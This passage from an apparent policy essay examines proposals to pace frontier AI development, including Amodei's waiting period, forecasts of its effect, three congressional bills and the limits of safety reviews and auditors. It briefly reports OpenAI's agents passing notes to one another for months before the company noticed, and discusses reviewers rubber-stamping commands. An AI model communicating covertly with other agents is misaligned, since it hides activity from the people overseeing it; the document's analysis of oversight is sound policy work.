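In their letter of July 2026, the employees asked for ways to slow automated AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed some that November in an outline for a law, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the outline's five parts. Frontier developers would have to assess risks whenever they start training a model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and could not train or deploy models whose safety had fallen too far behind their capability.

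Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days so that people have time to study each new model before it speeds up work on its successor.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait that applies only to research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

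Even a 60-day waiting period might not delay superintelligence much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In their forecast, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays were short because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier hoped that pacing would gain a year or two. If longer waits kept adding delay at the same rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months.

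A waiting period could still help find problems. But OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the company noticed, so it isn't clear that 60 or even 90 days would be long enough.

Anthropic's other steps required bigger sacrifices. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were and how secure the company had believed those systems to be. According to Parekh, Amodei calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can reverse all of them.

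In the essay, Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". March and Shapira's managers similarly distinguished gambling from risk-taking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts his claim without arguing for it. The case for outside limits holds either way. If Amodei is right, extra time allows better choices, and if he overrates Anthropic's control, outsiders have a chance to discover it.

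Axios reported that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The charge has some basis, because large companies can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than small ones. Hashim (2026) gave it some support in October, arguing in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a leaked bill Anthropic was circulating was weaker than one already before Congress and put the company's business interests first.

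The November plan fits the charge less well. It would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most small competitors would be exempt. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to shield itself would probably ask for the opposite. The waiting period would also hurt the leading company most, since its rivals could use the time to catch up. Anthropic might still gain from the plan overall, but a rule that benefits a company can also reduce risk.

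### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What else it would do |
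|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Require approval before a release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

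All three would take the final decision away from the developer, which no voluntary measure does. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest because it also covers internal use, where several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

The act's main weakness is timing. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would apply from the middle of 2028, to models that nobody has seen yet. Congress may not act that soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

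### What checks cost

Delaying a good model can do harm. Suppose a new model would save 20 lives a day by helping doctors, and a safety review takes 60 days. The delay would lead to 1,200 deaths that the model would have prevented. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model would kill two million people, a review certain to catch the danger would save 2,000 lives on average, which justifies the delay. A review with only a half chance of catching it would save 1,000 on average, fewer than the delay would lose. Amodei's waiting period would do less of this harm, because customers could use the model while the company's own researchers waited.

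Checks can also become routine. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals around the world introduced a safety checklist. When Ontario's hospitals adopted such checklists, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that the rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost all the hospitals reported using the checklist, but some staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Alternatively, the improvements in the first study may have had other causes. AI auditors who must approve dozens of releases a year could come to approve them routinely, like the users who approved nearly every command from Claude Code.

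Outside assessors may share the developer's assumptions, especially if they trained in the same field and use the same tests. The UK AI Security Institute trusted its test set-up much as the companies had trusted theirs. Before the financial crisis, three rating agencies approved many of the same mortgage securities, but their agreement provided little assurance because they had made similar assumptions about house prices.

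A regulator could test assessors by secretly giving them some models with known flaws and counting how many of the flaws they catch. Anthropic did something similar when it slipped dangerous commands into its testers' work. The regulator should have people from both inside and outside the AI industry design the flaws, since assessors are most likely to miss the kinds that nobody in their own field would think to plant.
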